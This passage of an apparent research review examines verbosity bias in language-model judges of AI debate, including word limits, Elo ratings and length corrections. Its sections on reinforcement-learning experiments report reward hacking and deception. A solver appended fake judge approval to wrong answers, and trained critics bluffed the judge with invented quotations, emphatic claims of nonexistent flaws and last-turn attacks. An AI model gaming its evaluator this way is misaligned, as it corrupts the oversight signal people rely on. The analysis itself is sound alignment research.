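These figures exaggerate the effect. The researchers kept a debate only if at least one model switched towards the verbose side and none switched away from it, and they regenerated the rest. Even if models sometimes changed their verdicts at random, this filter would leave only the changes that favoured length. The differences between models are more informative, because the filter didn't require any particular model to switch. They suggest that a length gap small enough to fit within a word band could sway some judges and not others.

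Watts and colleagues limited single answers to 300 words and still found that longer answers won 60% of the time, equivalent to an advantage of about 70 Elo points. But they didn't control for quality, and the longer answers may have been better.

Together, these results make it plausible that some judges still favour length under a word limit, but none of them measures how much of that preference is a mistake.

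### Adding rounds under the same limit

A limit on each turn doesn't limit the length of the whole debate. With 150 words per turn, two debaters can write up to 900 words in three rounds and 1,800 in six. If one side writes 80 more words per turn, the gap grows from 240 words after three rounds to 480 after six.

Khan and colleagues tested debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions, using GPT-4-Turbo debaters with best-of-16. With more rounds, GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate as a judge, but weaker judges became less accurate, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell significantly after two rounds. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. The researchers still used three rounds in their other experiments because debaters needed that many to criticise each other and respond.

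This shows that a weak judge can do worse in a longer debate even when each turn is short. It isn't evidence of verbosity bias, since the extra rounds give both sides more words.

The cause is less clear. Khan and colleagues think weaker judges struggle to weigh the arguments as rounds continue. They also suggest that the wrong debater becomes more persuasive, partly because the correct debater chooses its quotes poorly. In debates that human judges got wrong, debaters often repeated quotes from earlier rounds, so later rounds may have added many words and little evidence. But when GPT-4-Turbo scored candidate arguments, it rated the wrong side less convincing in later rounds. If the wrong side does become more persuasive, it may do so only to weaker judges.

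Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges can already answer these questions after the first round. The number of rounds made no significant difference in their own 2024 experiments, so the harm from extra rounds may depend on the judge and the task.

An experiment that fixed the total word count would help separate the effect of more rounds from the effect of more text. For example, two debaters could write 900 words in total, either in three rounds of 150 words per turn or in six rounds of 75. If weak judges did equally well with both, the amount of text would be the likely problem. If they did worse with six rounds, the number of exchanges would matter too, although very short turns could also be harder to follow.

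### Debates between copies of one model

The best argument that a word limit is good enough comes from debates between copies of the same model. Both copies have the same prompt and tendencies, so neither should write more on average. Khan and colleagues measured judge accuracy in such debates.

Individual debates can still be uneven in length, but this does little harm if chance decides which side writes more. Suppose the judge favours the correct answer by odds of three to one when both sides write the same amount, and the maximum gap of 80 words is worth 48 Elo points, as before. This gap multiplies the longer side's odds by 1.32.

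| Which side writes 80 words more per turn | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 75.0% |
| Either, at random | 74.6% |
| Always the correct side | 79.8% |
| Always the wrong side | 69.5% |

Even with the largest possible length gap in every debate, accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point if the longer side is random. If length depends on which answer a debater is defending, accuracy changes by about five points in either direction. Length could depend on the answer even with identical prompts, because the correct side may have more evidence to quote, or the wrong side may need more words to explain the evidence away. Khan and colleagues could check this by reporting the average word counts for the correct and incorrect sides.

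Length is harder to rule out as an influence on judges when different models debate each other. GPT-4-Turbo kept closer to 100 words than the other models, so its opponents may have written consistently more or less than it did. The remaining length preference is therefore a bigger concern for Elo ratings than for judge accuracy in debates between copies of the same model.

### Tests that would measure the remaining preference

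As of December 2026, no published debate study appears to have measured the residual length preference directly. Researchers could do so in several ways.

The cheapest is to analyse debates that already exist. Using debates between copies, they could fit

$$\log\frac{P(\text{judge right})}{P(\text{judge wrong})} = \alpha + \beta\,(w_c - w_w)$$

where $w_c$ and $w_w$ are the average words per turn on the correct and wrong sides. The judge's log-odds of being right at equal length are $\alpha$, and $\beta$ is the change for each extra word on the correct side. If 100 words were worth 60 Elo points, $\beta$ would be about 0.0035.

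This test needs many debates because gaps within the band are small. If the gap between the two sides had a standard deviation of 25 words and the judge were right about 75% of the time, 400 debates would give a standard error of about 0.0046, which is larger than the effect. Khan and colleagues had 20 debaters and 400 questions for debates between copies. If every debater argued every question, there would be 8,000 debates and the standard error would fall to about 0.0010, though reusing questions would make the estimate somewhat less precise.

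A positive $\beta$ wouldn't prove that the judge is biased, because the longer side may also have had better evidence. Adjusting for the number of verified quotes would only partly address this, because quotes differ in quality. An estimate near zero would show only that length made little difference within the band, and the judge could still be sensitive to length outside it.

*Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) used a similar regression to study how GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 ranked machine-written interviews. The researchers told both judges to ignore the conversation's length. Longer interviews ranked very slightly lower, but interviews with longer individual utterances ranked higher, and this effect was stronger. A judge may therefore respond differently to long turns and long transcripts. In debates with a fixed number of turns, longer turns also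 make the transcript longer, so researchers would have to vary the number of rounds to separate the two effects.

Padding one side within the band would be a more direct test of bias. Researchers could take a finished debate with turns of about 75 words and expand one side's turns to 145, without adding quotes or claims. The judge would read the original and the padded version, and any consistent shift towards the padded side would be a mistake. They would need to:

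- pad the correct side in some debates and the wrong side in others, to see whether the preference changes accuracy as well as win rates
- use padding that sounds authoritative as well as obvious filler, since some judges reward one and penalise the other
- have people check that the padding adds nothing relevant
- include turns shortened by removing real evidence, as Soumik did with single answers, to check that the judge still notices when content is missing.

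Finally, researchers could run a tournament with and without the limit, using the same debaters, questions and judge. This would show how much the limit changes the rankings, which matters most to anyone using Elo to choose a debater. If verbose debaters lost much of their lead under the limit, that would suggest length had been helping them. But the limit also leaves less room for evidence, so a change in ranking wouldn't by itself prove bias. The comparison also wouldn't show whether the judge still favoured longer turns within the band, so it would work best alongside the padding test.

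Khan and colleagues came closest to testing this with human judges. In one experiment, they compared debates with 80 to 110 words per argument against debates with 300 to 350, collecting 578 judgements on 32 questions. Human accuracy in debates without judge interaction stayed between 86% and 92% across their experiments with GPT-4 debaters, including this one, so the longer arguments probably made little difference to accuracy. But both sides had the same word limits in each version, so the experiment couldn't measure a preference for the longer side. They don't report a matching comparison for model judges.

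## Word limits when debaters are trained to win

Unlike the debaters in the previous section, debaters trained with reinforcement learning can learn what the judge rewards. A model tries many responses, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earned higher rewards. When the reward is the judge's verdict, training reinforces anything that sways the judge, including length.

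### How a small preference becomes a strategy

Suppose a debater writes either short or long turns, and the long ones win slightly more often. In a simple model of training, each step multiplies the odds of a long turn by the same factor:

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{\eta d t}$$

Here $p_0$ is the share of long turns before training, $p_t$ is the share after $t$ steps, $d$ is the extra win rate from a long turn, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose long turns win two percentage points more often, 5% of turns are long before training, and $\eta$ is 1. After 300 steps, the odds of a long turn have grown about 400-fold, and 95% of turns are long.

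These numbers are invented, and real training is much less tidy. But a two-point advantage would barely affect a ranking of untrained debaters, while in training the size of the advantage mainly determines how soon the debater adopts long turns.

Length is also easy to exploit because it can sway a judge on any question. Kenton and colleagues found indirect evidence for this in a 2026 debate-training experiment that trained models on only a fifth of the maths problems. A model rewarded for correct answers did much better on those problems than on new ones, and the gap was smaller for a model rewarded by a judge. They infer that ways of convincing a judge carry over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does. That result concerns persuasion in general, but a habit of writing long turns should carry over at least as easily.

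Best-of-N selection is a weaker test than training because it can only choose among arguments the untrained model already writes. Training can push a debater towards lengths it would almost never have produced before.

### The solver, the critic and the judge

In the main experiment, one model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash plays both the solver, which answers a competition maths problem, and the critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. Unlike in the debates about stories, the solver isn't assigned an answer, so it can try to give the correct one. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that is not changed by training. The judge solves about two thirds of the problems on its own. The solver starts slightly below that level and soon overtakes it.

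Each debate works as follows:

1. The solver reasons privately, then writes a visible solution of any length.
2. The critic reasons privately, then writes a visible critique under a word limit.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest.

If six of the eight votes go to the solver, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1. The critic's prompt states a word limit, and the gradual penalty described earlier also reduces its reward in proportion to the number of words over that limit. Kenton and colleagues report neither the size of the penalty nor how often critiques went over, so we can't check directly whether the penalty outweighed any reward gained by writing more.

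These rewards don't depend on the answer key, which the researchers use only to measure how often the solver is right and how often the judge is fooled.

### Training without a limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote much longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues report in a post that the solver's accuracy also collapsed in these runs.

The critic won on nearly every problem, and it must have done so largely by getting the judge to reject correct solutions. The solver began with an accuracy of roughly two thirds, so a perfect judge would have sided with the critic on only about a third of the problems.

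The critic's long attacks also damage the solver's training. Suppose a correct solution normally gets six of eight votes and a wrong one gets two, so being correct adds 0.5 to the solver's reward. If long attacks bring both solutions close to zero votes, being correct adds almost nothing. That would explain a plateau in accuracy, but a collapse probably needs a further cause. One possibility is that the same model plays both roles, so learning to write effective attacks may interfere with learning to solve problems.

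Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's dominance to verbosity bias in the judge. That is plausible, but they published no measurements from these runs, and other explanations are possible. A longer critique can allege more errors, each of which the judge has to check. They also point out in their post that the critic sees the solution before writing and can adapt its attack, while the solver has to write a solution that will survive any attack.

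The best evidence that length mattered is that the critic stopped dominating once a word limit shortened its turns. But a word limit also restricts how many objections the critic can raise. The runs therefore suggest that unlimited text let the critic exploit the judge, but they don't show that the judge would have preferred a longer critique with the same content.

### Training with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words

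The main comparison is between a solver trained with a word-limited critic and one trained without a critic. A third solver, rewarded by the answer key, shows roughly how well the model could do with perfect feedback.

| What trained the solver | Peak accuracy on new problems | Judge's agreement with the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell steadily |
| Judge with a word-limited critic | 74.7% | Stayed stable for much longer |
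| Answer key | 77.3% | No judge involved |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic but declined without one. On tasks with no answer key, researchers wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked, so they couldn't stop training then.

The gain in peak accuracy is small. Kenton and colleagues give a 99.87% probability that the critic improved it, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

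The stability may also have come from training the solver less. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers used a quarter of the learning rate from the solver-only runs, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. After the same number of steps, the solver may therefore have had less opportunity to learn how to fool the judge. A solver-only run with the same lower rate would show how much this contributed.

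The 74.7% figure pools four runs, one for each word limit and one with a different prompt for the critic. The researchers checked that the runs with different limits had similar training dynamics and peak accuracy, and that they varied about as much as the three solver-only runs did. This suggests the result doesn't depend on finding exactly the right limit. But a single run at each limit can't rule out modest differences, and the researchers don't report accuracy for each limit separately.

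They also tested nothing between 150 words and no limit, so the critic might start to dominate at 200 words or only at 2,000. Judges differ so much in how they treat length that researchers using another judge would have to find that threshold themselves.

The two-point gain measures the benefit of adding a critic whose turns are short, not the effect of the word limit alone, because the solver-only runs had no critic. The evidence for the limit's own effect is the contrast with the preliminary runs, which is large but poorly documented.

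### The solver had no limit

In most debates described earlier, both sides have the same word limit. Here the solver had no word limit in its first turn, while the critic could write at most 150 words. A judge that favours length might therefore favour the solver.

The solver's extra space could even be part of why the limit works. The critic has the advantage of seeing the solution first. If the extra space roughly cancels that out, the game stays balanced even though the judge still responds to length. In that case the limit handicaps the stronger side rather than keeping both sides equal.

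In the solver-only runs, extra text from the solver accompanied serious reward hacking. The solver learned to add commentary in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic and approved its own work. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included this commentary, and by 60%, almost all of them did. In one example, the solver reached a wrong answer of 128 to a puzzle about a secretary's pile of letters, then added several paragraphs of imagined praise, and the judge accepted the answer.

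Those paragraphs are padding, since they contain no further mathematics. But they may have persuaded the judge by telling it what to conclude, and a single sentence of fake approval might have worked as well. Kenton and colleagues no longer saw this behaviour late in training when a critic was present. They don't report whether solutions grew longer.

### Measuring the preference during training

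None of the runs measured whether the judge still favoured longer critiques under the limit. Data from training could help answer this, because the critic writes several independent critiques of each solution and the judge votes on each critique. Researchers could compare the votes with the lengths of critiques of the same solution, which would remove any effect of the solution's own length or quality.

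Longer critiques might still win because they explain an error better, so the padding test from the previous section would remain necessary. Ideally, it would be run at several points during training, because the critic might learn which kinds of padding work best on the frozen judge, even though the judge's preference can't change.

A simpler statistic would be the average length of critiques during training. If a critic with a 150-word limit gradually moved from 80 words to 149, extra words were probably earning it reward, but probably not if it settled at 80. Either result would be better evidence than stable accuracy of whether the critic still has an incentive to write more.

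### Emphasis and bluffing

With a limit of 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate, though the solver's accuracy remained stable. According to the post about the experiment, the critic wrote in capital letters and demanded a verdict against the solver, claiming a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. A word limit does little to prevent this, because capitals and bold text add no words.

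The researchers don't describe the style of the critiques written without the limit, so the experiment doesn't quite establish that the limit led the critic to learn emphasis in place of length. The critic may have learned to be emphatic in both cases, and the limit may only have made its critiques shorter.

Instructions didn't prevent it either. The judge's prompt said to ignore persuasive language and warned that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions, but it didn't mention length. One version of the critic's prompt told it to put the truth first and to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did this early in training, but later it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. A second version told it to present the strongest case against the solver, and training led to the same behaviour with both prompts. That makes sense, because the critic earned reward only when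 the judge rejected the solution.

Two published critiques show how similar a real objection and a bluff can look. Both are roughly 80 words long, so length would not have helped to tell them apart, and in both the critic claims to have found a single error that changes the outcome. In the first, the critic correctly pointed out that the solver had calculated a minimum from a value the variables could never take. In the second, the solution was correct, but the critic accused the solver of contradicting itself over a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and reached the right verdict both times.

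In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and telling it to answer in fewer than fifty words. This judge was much easier to deceive, and the critic relied mostly on false claims, such as invented quotations from the solution or accusations that the solver had misread the question. An invented quotation may be only ten words long, so even the strictest of the three limits leaves room for several.

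Letting the solver reply helped more. When the judge was weakened, its agreement with the answer key held up best if the solver could rebut the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. The rebuttal made the solver almost as accurate as it was with the normal judge and one critique. In Khan and colleagues' debates, by contrast, weak judges did worse with more rounds. The tasks differ a lot, and a judge can check a rebuttal about algebra against the solution in front of it, whereas Khan and colleagues' judges couldn't read the story.

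In its rebuttals, the solver learned to use bold text, capitals and accusations against the critic. The extra turn showed no benefit in preliminary runs with the normal judge.

How much this matters depends on what the debate is for. After training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critiques. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who defends a client whether or not they are guilty, and accept that the critic may lie as long as the solver learns to be correct. Some results support this view. When they told both players to mislead a weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge performed worse, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as without those instructions.

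But the argument only works while the solver's reward reflects the truth well enough. The researchers regard the critic's tactics as judge hacking, and worry that the word limit also keeps out some substantive critiques. Carro and colleagues, reviewing work on debate training, describe preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

### A looser cap in a similar experiment

Another team ran a similar experiment on easier maths problems at about the same time. Kenton and colleagues discuss it because the solver became more accurate even though the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. Each piece of the debaters' output, hidden or visible, could be at most 768 tokens, very roughly 575 words.

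With a weak judge, the critic learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more of them. In the version with a second critique, the critic sometimes began by agreeing with the solver and attacked only in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

This shows that a length cap doesn't by itself keep a trained critic from fooling the judge. We can't tell from it whether a tighter cap would have helped, because the team didn't vary the cap, and the models, problems and rewards all differ from those in the DeepMind experiment. But it does complicate the explanation of collapse, because a solver can apparently keep improving while the judge gets worse, provided correct solutions still earn somewhat more reward than wrong ones.

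### Earlier training on stories

In the main precedent, a 2024 experiment, Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate stories that the judge couldn't read. The model first imitated transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. It then wrote pairs of speeches for the same side, and training made it more likely to write the one that left the judge more confident in that side. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points during debate training. Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such improvement.

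The debaters' training objective contains no term for length. If the judge favoured longer speeches, training would usually have reinforced the longer of two otherwise similar speeches.

The rise in judge accuracy doesn't rule this out, because Arnesen and colleagues measured accuracy in debates between copies of the same model, where both sides would have learned to write more. A simple check would be to compare the average speech length of earlier and later versions of the debater.

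### Selection as a cheap substitute for training

Training debaters is expensive, so researchers want to find weaknesses in a debate format beforehand. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), from the research group Arcadia Alignment, used best-of-N selection as a stand-in for training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results. The researchers could then calculate which solutions would win as they selected more strongly on either side.

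The 28 problems covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the most persuasive critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no further difference to accuracy.

The prompts for critiques and rebuttals asked for one to three paragraphs, so their lengths could vary a lot. Arcadia Alignment tested whether debate helped merely by adding text, by giving a solver without a critic enough extra tokens for private reasoning to match the longest debate transcript. Debate still did better on programming and visual puzzles, while the extra reasoning did better on formal proofs. This controls for how much the models write in total, but doesn't test whether the judge prefers a three-paragraph critique to a one-paragraph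 one.

One could answer much of that question with their data. Each problem has 2,500 critiques, in 50 groups that each attack a single solution, and the judge scored them all. Across 28 problems that makes 70,000 scores, enough to detect even a slight tendency for longer critiques to score higher.

Two published critiques suggest that specific claims can matter more than length. Both attacked the same incorrect program, which used a formula to predict how long a random walk takes to visit every point on a branching path. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right after reading the longer critique, which tried several cases without finding an error. With the shorter critique, which presented a counterexample, the judge put that chance at zero.

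The counterexample was partly wrong. For a starting point with one neighbour on each side, the critique gave the true answer as 4, while the program's formula gives 6. The correct figure is 5, since the walk takes one step to reach the first neighbour and four more on average to reach the other. The critique was right that the formula fails, but the judge seems to have accepted its arithmetic without checking. A trained critic could learn that a precise number, which takes up only one word, is persuasive even when it is false.

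If ordinary critiques work as well as the most persuasive ones, developers could train only the solver and leave the critic untrained. The critic would then never learn to exploit the judge's preference for length, so a word limit would be much less necessary. However, Kenton and colleagues report that in preliminary runs, debate with an untrained critic did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes worse. The results may differ because choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions puts much less pressure on the solver than a full training run, which gives it far longer to find the weaknesses of a critic that never changes.

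## What short turns cost and how other corrections for length compare

A word limit removes useful words along with padding. The debater defending the truth may need those words more than its opponent, because a false claim often takes less space to make than to refute.

### Short accusations and long refutations

Suppose a solver has to find the real solutions of x³ + x = 2x² + 2. It rewrites the equation as x(x² + 1) = 2(x² + 1), divides both sides by x² + 1 and gets x = 2, which is correct. A critic replies in 12 words:

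> The solver divided by an expression containing x, so it lost solutions.

This sounds plausible, because dividing by such an expression often does lose solutions. A full refutation takes 48 words, counting each formula as one:

Dividing by an expression loses solutions only where that expression is zero. Here the expression is x² + 1, which is at least 1 because the square of a real number is never negative. The division therefore loses no real solutions, and x = 2 is the only one.

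With a limit of 30 words per turn, the accusation fits but the refutation doesn't.

The correct side of a debate sometimes needs fewer words. If a solver argues at length that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, the critic only has to point out that n = 40 gives 41 × 41. A word limit therefore does little harm when one counterexample settles the matter, and more when a debater has to explain why a step is valid or why a quote is misleading.

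Kenton and colleagues believe that their three word limits, which ranged from 50 to 150 words, kept the critic from explaining subtle errors in enough depth, even where a fuller explanation could plausibly have helped the judge. They did not measure this effect. Peak accuracy was similar at all three limits, so either the effect was small or the missing explanations needed more than 150 words.

Another of their experiments shows how hard it can be to convince a judge of the truth. They trained the critic with the answer key while keeping the solutions fixed. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when that was its only task, but it improved slowly when it had to bring the judge to the true verdict. They suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or its feedback was noisy. The length limit could also have left the critic too little room to explain, which they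 could test by repeating the training with a longer limit.

In runs without a critic, Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to write numbered steps, each within a set number of characters. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell rapidly. They speculate that following the format left the solver less capacity for the mathematics. The format and the length changed together, so we can't tell which lowered accuracy, but keeping each step short didn't stop the solver from exploiting the judge.

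### What human judges gained from longer arguments

The best test of whether short turns make human judges less accurate is Khan and colleagues' fifth experiment, which compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350. Over three rounds, a judge read 480 to 660 words in a short debate and 1,800 to 2,100 in a long one. Accuracy stayed between 86% and 92%, so tripling the length changed it by at most about six percentage points.

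A six-point difference would still matter, since it is the difference between 14 errors in 100 debates and eight. The experiment was too small to detect such a difference reliably. If the 578 judgements were divided evenly between the two lengths and between debate and consultancy, each group had about 145, and the 95% margin of error on the difference in debate accuracy was about seven points. The result is therefore compatible both with no loss of accuracy from short turns and with a loss of several points.

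In a survey that 16 of the 21 judges completed, 56% found longer debate arguments easier to judge, 38% found no difference, and 44% thought that more than three rounds would be useful. The survey took place before the fifth experiment, when Khan and colleagues hadn't yet enforced any word limits, so the judges were comparing debates whose lengths varied for many reasons. An argument that is easier to judge may also not lead to a more accurate verdict. A judge with a verbosity bias would probably find long arguments easier too, because they seem to settle the question.

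The researchers labelled the causes of each wrong human verdict in the final experiment, where debaters had at most 150 words per turn. These labels give a more specific idea of what extra words could fix. A single verdict could have several causes.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Share of wrong verdicts in debates | Would longer turns help? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct side chose its quotes poorly | 67% | Perhaps, if it added better quotes |
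| Correct side didn't answer its opponent adequately | 26% | Probably |
| Correct answer was hard to show with quotes | 26% | Probably |
| Judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% | Probably not |
| Correct answer needed large inferences | 14% | Probably |
| Debate was hard to follow | 9% | Probably not |

The last column is an inference, since Khan and colleagues didn't rerun these debates with longer turns. It suggests that accuracy might barely change with length because longer turns could help the correct side explain itself but also make the decisive line easier for a judge to miss.

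### Quotations without argument

Khan and colleagues' model judge was most accurate when debaters submitted only quotations, less accurate when they also submitted arguments in their own words, and least accurate with arguments alone. The researchers conclude that free text of any kind helps the wrong side persuade the judge. They kept both quotations and arguments in their main experiments because this is more natural for people to read.

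In the survey, 81% of human judges said they relied mostly on quotes, so they may have liked long arguments for the extra evidence. If so, separate limits on explanation and quotation, for example 50 words and 150 words, might work better than simply allowing longer turns.

That rule would suit some tasks better than others. The stories contain evidence for the correct answer, and a program can confirm that a quote is genuine. In the dispute over x² + 1, the judge needs an explanation and there is nothing to quote. The three versions may have differed in length, so the comparison doesn't show that quotes work better than arguments of the same length.

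### Length-controlled win rates

The main alternative to shortening the text is to let models write freely and correct the results for length afterwards. Researchers developed the methods below for single answers, so applying them to debate is still an extrapolation.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected the win rates of a benchmark in which models respond to 805 instructions. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The correction estimates what the win rate would have been if the two answers had been equally long. It has two steps:

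1. Fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the model, the difference in length and the instruction.
2. Set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

For model $m$ and baseline $b$ responding to instruction $x$, the predicted probability that $m$ wins is

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{sd}}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

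Here $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability, $\theta$ is a model's general quality, and $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two answers. The formula divides the difference in length by its standard deviation and then applies tanh, which gives each further word less effect. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and $\psi$ allows models to respond differently to difficulty.

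For example, suppose the quality difference is −0.2, $\phi$ is 0.6, the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer, and the instruction term is zero. The length term is then 0.6 × 0.76, or 0.46, so the log-odds are 0.26 and the model wins 56% of comparisons. Correcting for length by removing this term reduces the log-odds to −0.2 and the win rate to 45%.

To test the method, Dubois and colleagues told models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows the resulting win rates.

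| Model | Uncorrected, concise to detailed | Corrected, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline model) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |

The correction worked very well for the baseline model. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the gap in win rate between verbose and concise prompts shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 percentage points, although it shrank more relative to the model's win rates, which the correction raised. Part of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model told to be concise can leave out something useful.

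Across 38 models, the correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for this improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07). People may also favour length, so closer agreement with their votes doesn't prove that the corrected ranking is right.

The method works only if a model's longer answers aren't better than its shorter ones after the regression adjusts for the instruction. If a model writes more when it knows more, the correction removes some of the credit for its knowledge.

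For debates, researchers could add the same length term to the formula behind Elo ratings and then compare debaters at equal length. But Dubois and colleagues found that someone could raise a model's score by cutting short the answers on which it does badly, because the regression would then attribute the losses to brevity. To prevent this, they slightly penalised large values of $\phi$, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first. In debates, the same problem could arise without any cheating. A debater that concedes in one sentence loses with a very short turn, and the correction might attribute the loss to the turn's length.

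### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues' method, AdapAlpaca, avoids the regression by comparing each answer with a reference answer from the same length interval. For instance, it would compare a 350-word answer with a reference of 200 to 400 words.

They tested it on the concise and detailed GPT-4 answers described earlier, and on a third set written to improve quality. The table gives the win rates according to people and according to the GPT-4 judge.

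| Type of answer | People, ordinary reference | Judge, ordinary reference | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Improved quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

With matched references, the judge's win rates came within about one point of people's. Hu and colleagues contrast this with the length-controlled win rates, which differed from people's by 7 to 24 points.

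That comparison is unfair to the regression, which estimates the result at equal length but was compared with people's choices between answers of unequal length. It is better to compare it with people's choices with matched references. The length-controlled figures differed from those by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. Matching still did better, but by a much smaller margin.

Matching can't penalise needless length, however. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 preferred a redundant answer to a short reference, although the question was simple. Comparing the redundant answer with a longer reference removes its unfair advantage, but a model that always writes four times too much still isn't penalised for it.

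A word band in debate matches the lengths of the two arguments before the judge reads them, and the turns don't have to be short. In Khan and colleagues' long condition, the longer argument could be at most 1.17 times the length of the shorter, compared with about 1.4 times in the short condition. Researchers worried about subtle claims could therefore give both sides 300 to 350 words. The judge would have more to read, and each side could make more claims that the other has no room to answer.

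### Instructing the judge

Changing the judge's prompt takes almost no effort, but it works poorly against verbosity bias. Soumik compared nine strategies, including scoring rubrics, step-by-step reasoning, reading each pair in both orders and voting among several judgements. None reduced the bias consistently across models.

Telling judges to reason step by step made some of them more accurate, even though it increased most judges' preference for padding, as shown earlier. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label before and after Soumik added this instruction to the plain prompt. LLMBar is the benchmark with deliberately tempting bad answers.

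| Judge | Agreement on MT-Bench | Agreement on LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 65.2% | 74.0% → 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.4% | 73.4% → 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 65.5% | 80.0% → 83.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 66.2% | 83.5% → 83.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% → 66.0% | 66.5% → 70.5% |

Only Claude's gains are large enough to rule out chance. Its accuracy on the tempting answers rose by 13 points, but its length score shifted towards favouring longer text. A prompt can evidently make a judge more accurate without making it less sensitive to padding, so researchers need to measure both.

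The combined prompt, with reasoning, a rubric and both reading orders, raised agreement on MT-Bench further for three judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0%, the best result in the study. But on LLMBar, Llama's score fell from 66.5% to 53.5%. The combined method declares a tie whenever the judge's verdict changes with the reading order, which discards some correct verdicts when one answer is clearly better. This rule would work badly for debates, which always have one correct answer.

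None of these strategies simply told the judge to ignore length. Researchers gave that instruction in the study of job interviews described earlier, but interviews with longer utterances still ranked higher.

### Training the judge against the bias

Retraining changes the judge itself. Zhou and colleagues started with ordinary pairs of better and worse answers, then had GPT-4o write more bad answers that contained subtle errors but had a feature judges tend to favour, such as length, confidence or citations. GPT-4o also checked that the original answer was still better, which removed 11.9% of the new material.

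They trained two kinds of judge on this data:

- Judges that write out a verdict first imitated GPT-4o's reasoning on a small set of examples. They then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward for picking the correct answer.
- Judges that only produce a score learned to rate the good answer above the ordinary bad answer and the biased bad answers at the same time.

The main measure is again the share of correct verdicts that become wrong when a bias is added. Training with biased answers reduced this share from 26.9% to 10.8% for a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B that gives written verdicts. The same training without the biased answers reduced it only to 20.7%, so those answers account for much of the gain. For two scoring judges, adding the biased answers and the new training objective reduced the share from 33.3% to 12.2% in one and from 31.2% to 9.3% in the other. These figures average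 over many kinds of bias, so the effect on length bias alone could be larger or smaller.

The Qwen judge trained with biased answers did slightly worse on four other benchmarks of general ability than it did after the same training without them. The largest drop was 3.7 points.

A bigger concern is that the judges may have overcorrected. Adding an irrelevant feature should leave a fair judge's accuracy unchanged, but the Qwen judge was right 72.1% of the time on the original pairs and 77.4% on the biased ones. The two scoring judges improved by 5.0 and 6.5 points. In the training data, the extra answers with the tempting feature were always bad, so the judges may have learned to treat it as a sign of a bad answer. This shortcut would raise accuracy on the test, where the length edits also lengthen the worse answer and shorten the better one. The edits may also have made some bad answers worse,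 which would raise accuracy for a legitimate reason.

A judge that penalizes length would judge debates poorly when the correct side needs more words. To prevent this, researchers could pad good and bad answers equally often in training, and test the judge on pairs in which the longer answer is better.

### When a correction removes real quality

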